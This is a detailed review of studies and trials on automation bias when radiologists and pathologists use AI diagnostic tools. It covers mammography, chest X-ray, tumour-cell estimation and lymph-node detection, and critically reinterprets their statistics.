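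Inexperienced readers were also vulnerable to false alarms. When the suggested grade was too high, their average bias was more than three times that of the very experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a similar pattern in brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, this time both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. It may therefore take years to learn to dismiss an incorrect mark, as Taib and colleagues' veterans appeared to do.

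Pesapane led a mammography experiment that also included unaided reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 examinations, and that the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When readers saw the AI's grade first, they followed the altered grade in 36% of those cases. When they formed their own view first, they abandoned a correct reading for the AI's wrong one in 34%. The two least experienced readers followed the wrong grade more often than the two most experienced (42% versus 30% when they saw it first), but groups of two are too small for a firm conclusion.

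In both mammography experiments with planted errors, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, and Pesapane's team accept that no deployed system would err so often. Such a high rate makes the total harm larger than it would be in a clinic, but the harm from each error may be smaller, because readers who notice that a tool is often wrong have reason to check it. In a clinic, they could go weeks without seeing an obvious mistake. Sánchez, who reviewed this literature, concluded that the experiments do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

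It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that second readers reached the right final decision after a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI as when it came from a colleague.

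So doctors may be no more likely to accept wrong advice from software than from each other. But one tool can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while human colleagues tend to make different ones.

### Chest X-rays and errors that nobody planted

A chest X-ray study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich avoids several of these problems. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, it used 1,200 consecutive patients instead of a set with a high rate of disease, and the errors were ones the AI actually made. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read every case five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial tools. Sessions were 14 days apart, and the researchers randomised the case order.

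None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For lung nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several pairings of reader and tool were less accurate than the reader alone, because false positives increased. Even so, four of the five readers reported more confidence with AI, and three read 6 to 17 seconds faster per case. Some also asked a senior colleague for help less often.

The extra confidence is worrying because accuracy didn't rise with it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study that asked radiology residents why they revised their readings, may partly explain the added confidence. When residents changed a grade, the AI had often drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, but when only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If a junior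 doctor feels surer for that reason and so doesn't call a senior colleague, the patient loses the senior's review as well as the junior's independent judgement.

Lemke and colleagues' results also have limits. The correct answers came from the final clinical reports, with CT scans where available, so some of them rest on another radiologist's opinion. All five readers were fairly junior, and more experienced readers might have dismissed more of the false alarms. The readers may also have remembered some of the X-rays, since only two weeks passed before they read them again.

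The errors here ran in the opposite direction from those in the mammography experiments, where AI made readers clear more women. A plausible explanation is that a tool pulls readers towards its own threshold for calling an image abnormal, so its effect depends on the threshold they started with. Readers of a set full of cancers start out recalling too many people, so a tool calibrated for ordinary screening makes them recall fewer. Readers of ordinary chest X-rays may start with a higher threshold than the tool's. Nobody has tested this by changing a tool's threshold across both kinds of image, and the experiments also differed in their diseases, readers and displays.

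### Why readers respond differently

A much larger experiment gives little support for reserving AI for senior staff on the assumption that experience reliably protects readers. *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. Some became more accurate with AI and others less so. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

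Unaided skill was also a poor predictor of how much readers benefited from AI. A reader who does badly on some cases through bad luck will usually do better on them the next time, with or without AI, so measuring skill and benefit on the same cases makes weak readers seem to gain the most. Yu and colleagues found this pattern when they reused the cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another.

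These findings are compatible with the smaller experiments in which novices followed more wrong advice. Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of an AI that was mostly right. Novices may lose more than veterans when the AI is wrong and gain more when it is right, so the net effect could be similar for both groups. The smaller experiments isolated the effect of wrong advice, so they are more relevant to whether a person can catch a tool's errors.

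The size of the AI's error mattered more than any characteristic of the reader. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI predictions within 20 points of the truth reduced readers' own error by about 0.7 points on average, while predictions more than 80 points off increased it by about 17. Errors that large were very rare, but they did the most harm when they occurred, even though they should be the easiest to spot. Yu and colleagues warn that case difficulty could explain part of this, because images that mislead the AI may also mislead people.

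In these experiments no patient depended on the answer, so readers may have been less careful than usual, or more willing to experiment with the tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that had introduced a tool to detect blood clots in the lungs. The study covered more than 117,000 scans, some read before the tool arrived. Where the tool was in use, the radiologists' reports agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its positive ones. That difference need not mean the radiologists checked negative results less, because most patients scanned for a clot do not have one.

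In the first year the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, and by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations. The early rejections may themselves have been mistakes. The paper cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

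Individual radiologists still differed widely after years of use. Some rejected half of the clots the tool flagged, while others accepted nearly all. Radiologists who opened a moderate share of the tool's alerts, by hovering the cursor over them, agreed with its positive results 91% of the time, compared with 81% for those who opened very few or a great many. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who opened very few were bypassing the tool, while those who opened a great many were checking it closely.

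## Pathology experiments: how far AI advice moves a diagnosis

Most radiology experiments count right and wrong decisions. Pathologists also estimate quantities, which lets researchers measure how far advice moves a judgement even when the decision stays the same. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results of such an experiment, and Rosbach and colleagues published a fuller analysis in March 2026.

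The task was to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a piece of tissue. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, and direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates that a sample is above 25% when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

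The 28 participants all worked with pathology samples. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. Each judged 20 image patches (small areas cut from larger slides) on a website, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the patches they had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. The AI was a real cell detector, so its mistakes were genuine. It did very well on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest.

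The table gives the average distance between the participants' estimates and the true share, in percentage points.

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, found a larger improvement when 69 pathologists at a Swiss seminar did the same task on bowel cancer images. With AI, the typical spread of their estimates around the truth fell from 9.9 to 5.8 points.

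### What the 7% counts

The most quoted result is a 7% rate of automation bias. This is the rate of *negative consultations*, in which a person is right alone but wrong after bad advice. Because people rarely estimate a percentage exactly, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share.

Suppose the true share is 32%. A pathologist first estimates 34%, sees an AI estimate of 14% and settles on 24%. This is a negative consultation because the pathologist's estimate moved from the correct side of 25% to the wrong side. If the pathologist had settled on 26%, the consultation would not count as negative, although the error would have grown from 2 percentage points to 6.

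The 28 participants made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of these, they crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 were negative consultations. Since 38 out of 560 is 6.8%, the denominator is every estimate made with AI. That includes estimates that could not have produced a negative consultation, because the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong alone.

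For human control, the more useful rate is the share of correct judgements that people gave up when the AI was wrong. The papers do not report how many such judgements there were. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line for 5 of the 20 patches, and participants alone were right on 80% of those, there were 112 and the rate was 34%. If it was wrong on 8 patches, the rate was 21%. The anonymised responses are in a public repository, so anyone could work out the real figure.

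Rosbach and colleagues consider the total of 67 low and infer that pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them. But it's hard to say whether 67 is low without knowing how often the AI contradicted the pathologists, and that number is missing.

Some of the 38 reversals probably had nothing to do with the AI. Someone who estimates 27% one day might easily estimate 23% two weeks later. Nobody in the experiment judged the patches twice without AI, so there is no way to subtract this ordinary variation.

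Participants' estimates crossed the decision threshold in the wrong direction 38 times and in the right direction 29 times, even though their average error fell. The difference is small enough to be chance. Still, an AI whose mistakes fall near the threshold could make estimates more accurate on average without improving the decisions that depend on them.

The images came from public research collections and nobody's treatment depended on the estimates, so no patients received wrong answers. A report quoted in the trade magazine The Pathologist incorrectly calls the 7% "a figure that represents real patients receiving wrong answers."

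Negative consultations were equally common with and without a countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. Their average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but the difference could be chance because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

### How far the advice moved people

The weight of advice uses all the estimates, including those that stayed on the same side of 25%:

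weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The pathologist in the example above, who moved from 34% to 24% after seeing advice of 14%, gave that advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice, so a person who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 30% has a weight of −0.5.

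Rosbach and colleagues mostly used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining gap to the advice. The person who went from 40% to 30% moved 10 points and ended 30 points from the advice, so they score 10/40, or 0.25, even though they moved away from it. The researchers acknowledge that the variant doesn't capture the direction of the change. Random variation between the two sessions therefore counts as reliance, which makes the average of 0.51 hard to interpret.

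Their regression analysis, which keeps the direction of changes in the estimates, gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own first estimate a weight of 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as anchoring, a bias in which a number pulls a person's judgement towards it. But the average weight alone is not evidence of bias. It is sensible to give roughly equal weight to an adviser who is roughly as accurate as you are, and some participants were more accurate than the AI while others were less accurate.

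The more informative result is that participants moved further towards good advice than towards bad. The AI's advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. So participants seem to have told good advice from bad fairly well, without being able to ignore the bad.

This probably makes them look better than they are, though. The AI is most likely to be more accurate than a first estimate that was unusually poor, and a second attempt at the same patch would tend to be better with or without advice. That improvement would look like movement towards the AI. The opposite happens when the first estimate was unusually good.

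The weight people gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. This is firmer evidence than the size of the 38 errors, because it draws on all 560 estimates and the other measure of reliance also rose significantly. Relying on the AI a little more may have been reasonable, since people's own estimates were worse when they had to hurry.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance, measured from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so someone with over 15 years would score about 0.18 below someone with under five. But only two participants had under five years. Participants who had felt more confident working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale.

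By contrast, reliance was 0.08 higher for each point of confidence while using the AI. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured may lead people to rely on the AI more. It is equally possible that people feel surer after agreeing with something.

### When the AI agrees with a mistake

A count of overturned judgements leaves out cases where the AI supports a mistake the pathologist has already made. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this *false confirmation* in the same 28 people's estimates. For example, if the true share is 15%, the pathologist first estimates 30% and the AI estimates 35%, the AI's estimate seems to confirm the pathologist's, even though both are too high.

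In 78 of the cases where the participant's first and final estimates were both more than five points off, the AI's estimate was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the first estimate. In another 139 of these cases, the AI's estimate was further away.

| | AI close to the wrong first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
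| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that people give more weight to an AI that confirms their error. The 0.60 weight has a standard error of 0.17, as large as the difference between the two weights. When two estimates are close together, it is also hard to tell which one a person followed. And the comparison group includes cases where the AI was right, so the groups differ in more than whether the AI agreed.

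The difference in confidence seems more worrying, although it may simply arise because the patches on which people and AI agree look easier. A pathologist who agrees with an AI has less reason to look again or ask a colleague than one who disagrees, so if the pathologist and the AI are both wrong, the error may reach the report unnoticed.

The researchers expected time pressure to worsen false confirmation but concluded that it reduced it. Without a countdown, people's final estimates were about 65% as far from the AI's estimate as their initial ones. With a countdown, they were about 56% as far. The researchers interpreted this as a weaker link between agreement and acceptance. But the numbers would be the same if people under time pressure moved 44% of the way to the AI's estimate instead of 35%, whether or not the AI agreed with them.

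### An earlier warning from liver cancer

One of the first experiments to give pathologists an AI assistant already showed the risk. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) asked 11 pathologists to tell apart the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction matters because a transplant is widely accepted for one and often ruled out for the other. Each pathologist read 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the assistant and once without it. In every session, they had the assistant for half of the slides. For those slides, they picked an area, uploaded it and received a probability for each cancer.

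Overall accuracy barely changed, from 89.8% alone to 91.4% with the assistant. That average hid two large effects in opposite directions.

| | Alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tumours (grades 1 and 2) | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Hardest tumours (grade 3) | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

Bad advice probably explains most of the fall from 76% to 31% in the bottom row, and the difficulty of the cases explains the rest. The 76% covers all the grade 3 tumours, while the 31% covers only those the assistant got wrong, which were probably harder for people too. Kiani and colleagues also compared readings of the same slides with and without assistance, and found that a wrong prediction cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of their unassisted level. A pathologist who would be right 76% of the time alone would therefore be right roughly 44% of the time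 after a wrong prediction.

The pathologists did best with help from an assistant that was less accurate than they were, and was right 84% of the time on its own. Kiani and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI noticed different things, which is when a human check adds something.

### Why 7% looks mild

The 7% figure sounds reassuring beside these results, or beside the mammography experiment in which inexperienced readers graded only 20% of images correctly after a wrong suggestion, mostly because it has a different denominator. It covers all cases, whereas the 20% covers only those with wrong advice.

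The losses from wrong advice in the two studies are much closer when measured as a share of all readings. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. If wrong advice lowered the inexperienced readers' accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points on those images, they lost 6 to 12 correct answers per 100 readings. In the liver study, the assistant was wrong in 16% of readings. If the pathologists would have been right on 80% of those without the assistant, cutting their odds of being right to a quarter would lower that to 50%, a loss of about 5 correct answers per 100 readings.

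In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without an AI they had built, in random order and four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings that used it.

| What to count | Out of | Rate |
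|---|---|---|
| Right alone, wrong after bad advice (12) | All readings with AI (5,264) | 0.2% |
| Right alone, wrong after bad advice (12) | Readings in which the AI was wrong (120) | 10% |
| Right alone, wrong after bad advice (12) | Readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone (at most 39) | At least 31% |
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer (93) | Readings in which the AI was wrong (120) | 77.5% |

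The first rate fairly measures how much harm the AI did, and it is tiny because the AI was rarely wrong. The third best measures whether people could resist a wrong answer when they knew the right one, and it is not reassuring. The last mixes deference with shared error, because in 81 of the 93 matches the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Those 81 are the cases in which false confirmation could occur.

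Pathologists in this trial made far more errors by ignoring correct AI advice than by following incorrect advice. They got about 8% of the AI-assisted readings wrong, or some 440, and the AI was wrong in at most 120 of those. In the remaining cases, more than 300, they gave a wrong diagnosis although the right one was on the screen.

The effect of bad advice also depends on the task. Someone estimating a percentage can move halfway towards a wrong percentage from the AI and often stay on the correct side of the 25% cutoff, but there is no halfway answer when choosing between two cancers.

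### What patches leave out

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the researchers had already chosen the piece of tissue. This is fairly realistic for tumour-cell estimates, which pathologists normally make within a selected area. For most diagnoses, though, a pathologist has to search a whole slide and decide what to examine more closely. An AI that fails to mark a small cancer could lead them to miss it, and an experiment on preselected pieces of tissue cannot detect that kind of error.

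In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists read whole slides from 115 throat biopsies, with and without AI. With AI, the share of invasive cancers they found rose from 83% to 89%. They still missed cancer in 35 of 312 readings, and the AI had also missed it in 19 of those.

All 19 errors came from six slides with confusing features, such as crushed tissue or a cancer growing beneath a normal surface. On four of the six, pathologists had found the cancer when working alone. The AI's output had low confidence scores on all six, but the less experienced pathologists followed it anyway, sometimes diagnosing the tissue as harmless. The specialists' mistakes were less serious because they at least recognised a high-grade precancerous change. The study shows that such errors happen, but with so few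 slides and readers, it is weaker evidence about who makes them.

Rosbach and colleagues list other ways in which their experiment differed from laboratory work. Participants had no clinical history and no other views of the tissue, and they may have been less careful than they would be with a real patient's case. Time pressure in a laboratory comes from a backlog of cases rather than a ten-second clock. The AI also showed examples of the cells it had classified, which may have made participants trust it more.

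A pathologist with doubts about a real case can also order another stain, and having AI available may affect that choice before any advice appears. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes a pathologist who noticed a tiny abnormal area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain to confirm this. The pathologist expected the AI to flag the area, which would support ordering the stain. The AI did flag it, and the diagnosis changed to a low-grade cancer. Even before seeing the output, the pathologist was not judging the case quite as they would have without the AI. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the unaided estimates two weeks earlier, but a hospital that uses AI every day has no such baseline.

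## Prospective trials: whether patients do better when doctors use AI

The reading experiments focused on what happens when a tool is wrong. Prospective trials measure the net effect on patients, which includes the benefit when the tool is right.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the best evidence so far that patients can do well when doctors use AI. It was the largest trial of AI in any kind of cancer screening when its final results appeared in January 2026.

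### How MASAI used AI

The women attended four screening sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and radiologists at one hospital unit in Malmö read all the mammograms. Half of the women had standard double reading without AI. For the other half, a program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more.

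*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, reports that readers saw the AI's score from the start. They looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then with them. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

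Some workflows hide the AI's output until later to limit automation bias. Lång and colleagues instead wanted the score to sway readers, writing that they aimed to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI." Readers should need stronger evidence to recall a woman they know is at low risk than one they know is at high risk. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had suggested that programmes could deliberately use AI to shift readers' thresholds, which is close to what MASAI did.

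The safety analysis shows how the work divided in the AI arm.

| Score | Reading | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One reader, no marks | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One reader, with marks | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two readers, with marks | 2,875 | 208 |

So 92% of the women had one human reader instead of two. Among the lowest-scoring examinations, readers found one cancer in about 5,000. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is one cancer in about 100 hours of reading. These are very poor conditions for staying alert, and the figures can't show how many cancers the readers missed.

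Readers used their own judgement about the women with the very highest scores. Despite the instruction, they recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. They cleared the other 301, about 60%. Some of those women may also have had cancer, since the safety analysis came too early to count interval cancers.

### What MASAI found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results for 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The counts in this table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

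| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the safety analysis, radiologists also made 44% fewer readings in the AI arm than in the other arm (46,345 versus 83,231).

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers set out to show that reading with AI was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin they had fixed in advance. A non-inferiority trial requires the whole confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, to stay within the margin. This is a stricter test than finding no significant difference, which doesn't prove that two methods are equally good, because a small trial will often miss a real difference.

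MASAI's non-inferiority margin was 20% more interval cancers, which in a group of this size means about 112 instead of 93. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI arm passed narrowly. That range corresponds to about 61 to 110 interval cancers.

The margin is partly a value judgement. Lång and colleagues chose it with the saved reading time in mind, so someone who cared less about workload could reasonably ask for a stricter one, such as 15%, which the trial would have failed to meet.

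ecancer and other outlets describe the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The difference is only 11 cancers, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts it at 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, such as 38 larger or more advanced tumours against 48, but Gommers and colleagues present those comparisons only as description.

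The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so finding extra cancers raises it even if just as many interval cancers appear later. If the AI arm had found its 338 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, and about two-thirds of the improvement would have remained.

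Some of the 76 extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and those women may gain from earlier treatment. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and Lång and colleagues mention such overdiagnosis as a concern. In the safety analysis, readers found 60 *in situ* cancers (those that have not spread into the surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without it. The team plans to study the next screening round. If AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, readers should then find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group.

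*AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (ReachMD, 2026) describes a randomised trial of lung scans at health check-ups. The nodule detection rate was 52.9% with AI and 32.6% without it, and radiologists using AI recommended more follow-up scans. Nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during the reported follow-up, so the trial does not show that finding more nodules helped patients.

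In MASAI, women in the AI arm did about as well as women who had two human readers, or perhaps better, even though most of them had only one. It's less certain how far this applies elsewhere, because all the readers worked at one unit, 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and the trial used one program and one make of X-ray machine.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

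OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, whose results appeared in March 2026. The trial used the same version of Transpara but let it clear low-scoring examinations (1 to 7) without a human reader, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Each of the 31,301 women also had standard double reading without AI, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same images and no woman had to depend on the program alone.

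The AI strategy cleared 19,917 examinations (64%) without a human reader and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. It also recalled more women, 5.5% instead of 4.8%. This relative rise of about 15% exceeded the 5% margin, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. Allegretto mistakenly reports that it passed in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

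Because every woman had both kinds of reading, the trial shows which cancers only one of them found. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but missed 24 that standard reading found. The program cleared 11 of those 24 by itself. The other 13 must have scored 8 or more, so radiologists with AI support looked at them and did not recall the women. Deference may have contributed, although two pairs of readers will always disagree about some cancers.

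Nine of the 11 cancers that the program cleared were on tomosynthesis, a kind of three-dimensional mammogram. That leaves two among roughly 10,800 low-scoring ordinary mammograms, or 0.19 per 1,000. In MASAI, single readers who could see the low score found 0.20 per 1,000 in the same score range. If a low score made readers careless, MASAI's readers should have found cancers at a lower rate than the Córdoba readers, who worked without AI, but the rates were about the same. However, two cancers are far too few to show whether low scores make readers careless, and the two trials invited women of different ages.

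The trial couldn't compare interval cancers, because each woman had both kinds of reading. Cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed don't appear in the results, so 11 is a minimum.

The practical case for leaving out the human reader is that double reading those 19,917 examinations took almost 40,000 readings and found 11 cancers. But under the AI strategy, people controlled what happened to those examinations only by choosing where to set the threshold. Allegretto reports that the researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

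### Faster X-ray reports without faster diagnosis

The English trial LungIMPACT tested the use of AI to prioritise chest X-rays. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software alerted staff to X-rays it classed as abnormal so that they could report on those first. On other days, it sent no alerts.

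AI prioritisation of chest X-rays cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. However, the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, and lung cancer diagnosis took 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Woznitza says the bottleneck is everything that happens after reporting.

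Readers could see the AI's findings on every day of the trial, so LungIMPACT can't show whether AI made them more accurate. Their reports differed from the AI's findings in 30.3% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these cases and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which seems to include 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed.) Readers said they could quickly dismiss most of the AI's false alarms.

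So these readers weren't simply copying the AI, but it's less clear whether their disagreements helped people with lung cancer. The next table covers the 558 people diagnosed with it. An X-ray counts as abnormal if the AI or the reader recorded any finding.

| Who called the X-ray abnormal | People | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and AI | 450 | 38 |
| Reader only | 22 | 50 |
| AI only | 53 | 106 |
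| Neither | 33 | 177 |

The AI called 55 of these X-rays normal, but readers reported something in 22 of them. Readers also reported nothing in 53 of the 503 X-rays that the AI called abnormal. A reader who always deferred to the AI would have flagged those 53 and missed the 22, and would also have raised thousands of false alarms in healthy people. Woznitza and colleagues know of a definite reader error in only a few of the 53 cases, and in some of the others the AI may have flagged something unrelated to the tumour.

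### Lymph nodes in Utrecht

There is less prospective evidence in pathology. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports on CONFIDENT-B, a trial of 190 sentinel lymph node specimens at a Dutch university hospital. Sentinel nodes are the first lymph nodes that fluid from a breast tumour reaches, and finding cancer cells there often changes the treatment.

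When a pathologist sees no cancer on the ordinary slides, the Utrecht laboratory makes extra slides with a stain that highlights tumour cells, at about €25 each. The trial tested whether AI could reduce the need for these extra slides. Five breast pathologists alternated every two weeks between working with AI (100 specimens) and without it (90), so allocation was not random.

Pathologists needed the stain to find the cancer in 10 of 25 cases (40%) with AI and 15 of 34 (44%) without it. The main reported result, a 32% lower relative risk, appears only after the researchers adjust for the size of the tumour deposits. The adjustment makes sense because the AI arm happened to have fewer large deposits, which are easy to see, but the main finding then depends on a statistical model of 59 cases. Pathologists also worked faster with AI, taking 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen instead of 6 minutes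 4 seconds, though a researcher timed only 27 specimens.

On the ordinary slides, pathologists with AI found 8 of 10 deposits in the middle size range (up to 2 mm), compared with 7 of 14 without it. The AI had outlined one of the two that they missed, in the colours it used for low and medium suspicion. The researchers assume that the pathologist didn't review those outlines. If so, it was probably because an average slide had about seven low-suspicion outlines and very few of them were cancer.

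The extra stain then revealed the cancer. It kept patients safe in this trial whether or not the pathologist was paying attention. Yet van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose dropping the stain for most patients when a pathologist with AI finds nothing. One reason is that the AI missed only one of 24 deposits in this size range, and that one was in tissue too damaged to show it. Twenty-four is a small sample for such a decision, and the paper's confidence interval includes a miss rate of one in five. Without the stain, the pathologist and the AI would be the only checks on each other's mistakes.

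### How the experiments and the trials can both be right

MASAI didn't measure how often readers found cancers that the AI had missed, so its results don't contradict the reading experiments, in which Taib and colleagues' readers found far fewer of those cancers.

Much of the gap arises because cancers missed by the AI were far more common in Taib and colleagues' experiment than in screening. They made up nearly a quarter of the experiment's cases. If Transpara missed a quarter of the 420 cancers in MASAI's AI arm, a reader would come across one such cancer in about 500 examinations. Even a large drop in sensitivity on such rare cases adds few missed cancers in total, and the AI's help with other cancers can outweigh them.

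In the Córdoba trial, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and missed 24 that standard reading found. MASAI shows only the net difference, which was 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. If that difference is a real effect, AI could have prevented 11 interval cancers and caused none, or prevented 40 and caused 29.

The workflow probably helped too. MASAI's readers looked at the images before they saw the AI's marks, and 85% of the cancers they found in the safety analysis came from examinations that went to two people. If one reader deferred to the AI on one of those examinations, another person still read it. In another prospective study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI's result and saw it only at the meeting that decided on suspicious cases.

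For most women, MASAI compared one reader with AI to two readers without it, so the good results could hide some loss of attention by the reader using AI.

Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate was the same in both arms. But that rate only reflects errors of commission, where readers flag a cancer that isn't there. A cancer that readers miss because the AI gave it a low score shows up later as an interval cancer, if at all. The final results make a large rise in such misses unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

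Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team is running the same program on the control arm's mammograms. This will allow a more direct test, comparing readers with and without AI on examinations with similar scores. If readers with AI find fewer of the low-scoring cancers, deference is a likely reason, although most women with low scores in the AI arm also had one reader instead of two. The team is also checking which interval cancers were visible in hindsight.

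### Why a decline in skill would be hard to see

None of these trials tested whether doctors who had come to rely on AI could still do the job without it, and some of the designs would tend to hide a decline. Before each session, MASAI's radiologists rolled a die to decide which arm they would read. This stopped the better readers from ending up in one arm, but it also meant that everyone kept practising without AI in about half of their sessions. If AI had weakened their skill anyway, they would have done worse in the control arm, and AI would have looked better by comparison.

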